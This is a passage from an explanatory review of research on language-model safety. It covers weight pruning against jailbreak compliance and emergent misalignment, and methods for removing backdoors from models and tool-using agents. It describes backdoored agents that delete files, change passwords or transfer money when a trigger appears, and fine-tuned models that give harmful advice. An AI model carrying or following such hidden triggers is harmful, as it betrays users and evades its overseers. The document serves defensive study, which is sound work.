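For almost all pairs of harm categories, pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. For example, pruning the weights found from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The tests used the combined attack, which disables refusals and supplies the opening words of a harmful answer, so an increase in refusals couldn't account for the results.

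The researchers then compared the lists of pruned weights using the Jaccard index:

*J* = number of weights in both lists / number of weights in at least one list

If one list contains weights 12, 40 and 77 and the other contains 12, 77 and 95, two of the four distinct weights are in both lists, so *J* = 0.5. In all three models, the lists for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially. A list for a kind of harm had almost no overlap with a list for trivia questions.

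Part of that contrast may come from the method. Before pruning, B-TAP rules out any weight that matters a great deal for ordinary instructions, so the comparison could have missed weights used for both hate speech and trivia. The effect of pruning on the models' answers is better evidence that different kinds of harm depend on some of the same weights.

The edit also lowered harmfulness scores in other languages. Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using English requests, then translated the test requests into nine other languages. With no other jailbreak, the average score across these languages and English fell from 0.085 to 0.005 in Llama and from 0.066 to 0.017 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. In the Qwen model, Swahili had the highest score after pruning, at 0.049, down from 0.131.

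An edit that reaches a broad range of cases can also affect harmless requests on nearby subjects. The researchers use this to explain why the pruned Llama refused so many ordinary questions about personal finance.

#### Reach to other behaviours

In the same experiments, however, Orgad and colleagues found little overlap between the weights that a model uses for different behaviours. They listed the weights used to give harmful answers, refuse harmful requests, explain why those requests are harmful and recognise them as harmful. No two of the four lists had a Jaccard index above 0.033.

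Pruning the top-ranked weights for one behaviour can still change another, even when the two lists of weights barely overlap. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, pruning the weights for explaining harm raised the harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51. The researchers suggest that some of those weights also contribute to refusals. An owner therefore needs to test the behaviours themselves.

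### Preventing narrow bad training from spreading

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In one case, a model trained on insecure code recommended expired medications to a bored user. Orgad and colleagues studied three other kinds of training data: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice.

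Each dataset had 6,000 examples. The procedure was:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer the other 1,000 questions.
3. Use those answers to score the weights, and prune the selected weights in the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on bad advice about the same subject or a different one.

They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in two formats. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and was unrelated to the subject of the training data. The last condition matters because a model trained on reckless financial advice is likely to give reckless answers about money.

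Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models for all three subjects. After training on bad medical advice, for example, an unpruned Qwen model advised someone who was fed up with her husband to steal from him, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy. In most cases, pruning the weights found from one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The lists of weights for the three subjects overlapped more with one another than with a list for trivia questions.

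Pruning limited how far the bad advice spread, but the models could still learn the narrow behaviour. When a second model rated how strongly their answers showed it, they scored about the same as unpruned models given the same training. Pruning usually did little damage to general ability, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen became noticeably worse at coding after pruning for extreme-sports advice.

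Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. An edit that stops a model from complying with harmful requests may therefore do little to reduce unrequested harmful advice.

These results demonstrate prevention rather than removal, because the researchers pruned the weights before the fine-tuning that would have caused the misalignment. That fine-tuning may change many other weights, which could sustain the behaviour if the same edit were made afterwards. To test removal, researchers would have to prune the misaligned model and ask the questions again.

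Repairs made after fine-tuning can miss a domain. In the lending experiment by Seth and colleagues, the weight repair missed unfair lending requests.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

An owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping the original will disappear too. BD-VAX also plants invented backdoors, but uses them to choose which neurons to edit. The methods below retrain the model without locating particular weights, so their results can be compared with those of weight edits but don't show that weight edits work.

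#### How Locphylax works

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose a two-stage method called Locphylax. The owner needs the model and some clean training data.

In the first stage, the owner teaches the model two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both produce the same harmless response, "What can I say". The training loss is

loss on clean examples + loss on both sets of triggered examples + α × clustering loss.

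The clustering loss pulls the model's internal responses to the two triggers together. If *h* is the list of activations in the last layer for a triggered input, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two triggers, each input contributes

‖*h* − μ₁‖² + ‖*h* − μ₂‖²,

averaged over the inputs for its trigger. The number α is a power of ten that gives the two parts of the loss a similar size. If the other losses start at 2.5 in total and the clustering loss starts at 340, then α = 0.01.

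Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's unknown trigger often begins to produce the new harmless response as well. In the second stage, the owner trains the model to answer normally when the input contains the known triggers. If the attacker's trigger now relies on the same mechanism, this training should also make the model answer normally when that trigger appears.

An experiment on a Qwen model supports this explanation. The researchers disrupted one attention head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly over the text. Before they planted the new backdoors, the most important layer for the original backdoor was layer 18, and disrupting a head there weakened that backdoor by about 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4, as it was for the new backdoors, and disrupting a head there weakened the original backdoor by 94% on average.

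#### How far Locphylax reaches

The main tests used backdoors planted by fine-tuning on film-review sentiment, with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the three triggers. PDB is another method that plants a defensive backdoor.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
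| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 94% to 95% with Locphylax. The paper's headline average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks" equals the average of the last row, so it appears to cover only the sentiment task. The paper also claims an advantage of at least 28 points over the other defences, but Fine-mixing averages 18.5% in this table, only 14 points above Locphylax.

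These tests show that removal can work when the owner's triggers differ from the attacker's. Lin and colleagues also applied Locphylax to models whose backdoors came from preference training, in which an attacker rewards harmful answers to triggered prompts, and to models with a backdoor written directly into the weights. Afterwards, attack success rates across these settings were between zero and 8.25%.

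A further test used a different behaviour, in which the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Locphylax reduced the attack success rate from 96% to zero in Mistral and from 100% to zero in Qwen, though both figures appear to come from only 26 examples. Fine-mixing also reached zero in Qwen.

### Which backdoors disappear together

Removing one backdoor affects others to different degrees. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested this in language models, including Llama-3-8B, by planting backdoors of several classes and training the model to remove one at a time. Removing one often suppressed others in the same class and in different classes. The backdoors' success rates did not change in a control run, so further training alone did not explain the suppression.

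Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the language of the answer weakened one that changed its capitalisation, and vice versa. Backdoors that produced a fixed continuation were an exception. Removing them weakened some of the other classes, but their own average ASR stayed close to 100% when other classes were removed. The paper suggests that fixed continuations may use a broader or more robust mechanism. An owner who plants and removes a different kind of backdoor could therefore leave a fixed-continuation backdoor working.

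#### Hidden backdoors in agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied the same approach in software agents that can use tools, each a version of Qwen3-8B. The triggers were a particular location, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. The harmful actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

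In 115 experiments, the researchers planted an original backdoor, A, and then tried to plant a known backdoor, B, with a different trigger and action. B failed to install in 15 experiments, and the other 100 ended as follows.

| What happened to A after B was added | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised A's trigger but no longer carried out A's action | 19 |
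| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

Adding a known backdoor therefore erased the original a little more than half the time. The table doesn't separate the effect of the new backdoor from that of further training in general. In the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, harmless training alone greatly weakened the backdoors.

When behaviours A and B had triggers of the same type, for instance two locations, adding B always either erased or rerouted A. An owner who doesn't know A's trigger can't deliberately choose a matching type for B, but could try several.

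Huang and colleagues then trained the agents to stop responding to B. A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs where the training examples simply completed the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 where the examples taught the agent to announce that it had recognised B's trigger and then refuse B's action. Adding B had already stopped A in many of these runs, so the figures don't measure how often this last stage removed a backdoor that still worked.

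#### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can also plant several backdoors together. When Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four backdoors into the same agent and then added an unrelated one, they erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors, or about 36%.

Removing a backdoor that the owner already knew about worked better. For each backdoor in a group, the researchers trained the agent to ignore that backdoor's trigger and then measured the others. This reduced the success rate of 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%) to below 5%.

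| Backdoors in the agent | Other backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| Two | 4 of 6 |
| Three | 18 of 18 |
| Four | 30 of 36 |

Removing a network-address backdoor had the least effect on the other backdoors. In one agent, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time afterwards. The backdoors in a group also came from the same training run and used examples with the same structure, which may have made them easier to remove together than backdoors from unrelated attackers.

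In a harder version, the owner knew none of the original triggers. The researchers added a new backdoor to agents that already had several, then trained away only the new one. This also removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases.

How an attacker prepares the training examples can matter as much as the trigger. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had kept success rates of 54% to 77% after B was added, and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well before B was added, but adding it erased four of the five. A defence that works on backdoors from one source may therefore fail on the same triggers and actions from another. Five cases from one agent model are too few to show how often this happens.

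### When a low attack success rate is misleading

Many backdoor tests count an attack as successful only if the model produces the attacker's original output or action. The attack success rate can therefore fall to zero while the trigger still changes what the model does.

In one experiment, researchers took an agent that had learned to email an outside party when the user was in Miaoli, and taught it to delete a file when the user was in Montebello. Miaoli no longer caused the email, but the agent still treated it as a trigger. Across ten rerouted pairs with triggers of the same type, the first trigger caused the second action 58% of the time on average. A test that looked only for the first action would have counted these backdoors as removed.

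Some of the 56 erased backdoors were also rerouted. The agent no longer announced that it had recognised A's trigger, but it sometimes carried out B's action anyway. In these experiments, B's action came from the same list of harmful actions as A's. A real defender would choose a harmless action, so rerouting would do less damage, but A's trigger would still control the agent.

The attack success rate (ASR) can also fall because the model's output is broken. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) criticises existing retraining methods for making models perform worse on triggered inputs instead of neutralising the trigger. Training a classifier against the attacker's label makes every other label more likely, including the wrong ones, so the ASR may fall to zero even if the classifier still mislabels every triggered image.

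A model can also get a low harmfulness score because its answers are incoherent. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that Llama used to explain harm, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 85% to 23%. Its harmfulness score was still only 0.03, because most of its answers made little sense. They averaged 0.23 for coherence on a scale from zero to one.

Some measures have the opposite flaw and can overstate how much harmful behaviour remains. One way of scoring jailbreaks counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Orgad and colleagues found that this counted meaningless text from their pruned models as harmful compliance. Another measure was based on harmful content anywhere in an answer, so it could count text that the model had copied from the attacker's prompt.

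#### Comparing behaviour with and without the trigger

A better test is to run the model on the same tasks with and without the trigger and record everything that changes, including accuracy, coherence, refusals and unexpected actions. It also helps to run a clean control on the same pairs, because some triggers should change the answer. A user who writes in French should get a reply in French, and a user in Reykjavik should get a different weather forecast from a user elsewhere.

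For any one measure, the remaining effect of the trigger is

(edited model without trigger − edited model with trigger) − (control without trigger − control with trigger).

Suppose an edited classifier labels 92% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 30% of pictures with the trigger, and never gives the attacker's label. Its attack success rate (ASR) is zero, but the trigger still lowers its accuracy. If the control scores 92% on ordinary pictures and 90% on pictures with the trigger, the remaining effect is (92 − 30) − (92 − 90) = 60 points.

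For an agent, the same comparison between triggered and ordinary tasks should cover every action it takes. If the agent never sends the attacker's email but deletes a file in 58 of 100 triggered tasks and in none of the matching ordinary ones, the comparison would show that the trigger now causes a different action. Researchers can run this test because they planted the trigger. An owner who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can run it only on backdoors they have planted themselves, which may not behave like the attacker's.

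A model can pass the comparison and still contain traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined an agent that had transferred money when the user connected from certain network addresses. After the repair, it completed the user's task normally. They estimated which words each layer's activations made more likely, and words linked to the old trigger were still among the top ten in some layers. Khilar also found a trace of a backdoor that no longer worked, so such traces don't show that the trigger still has any effect. A relearning test with a clean control would show whether the traces make the backdoor easier to restore.
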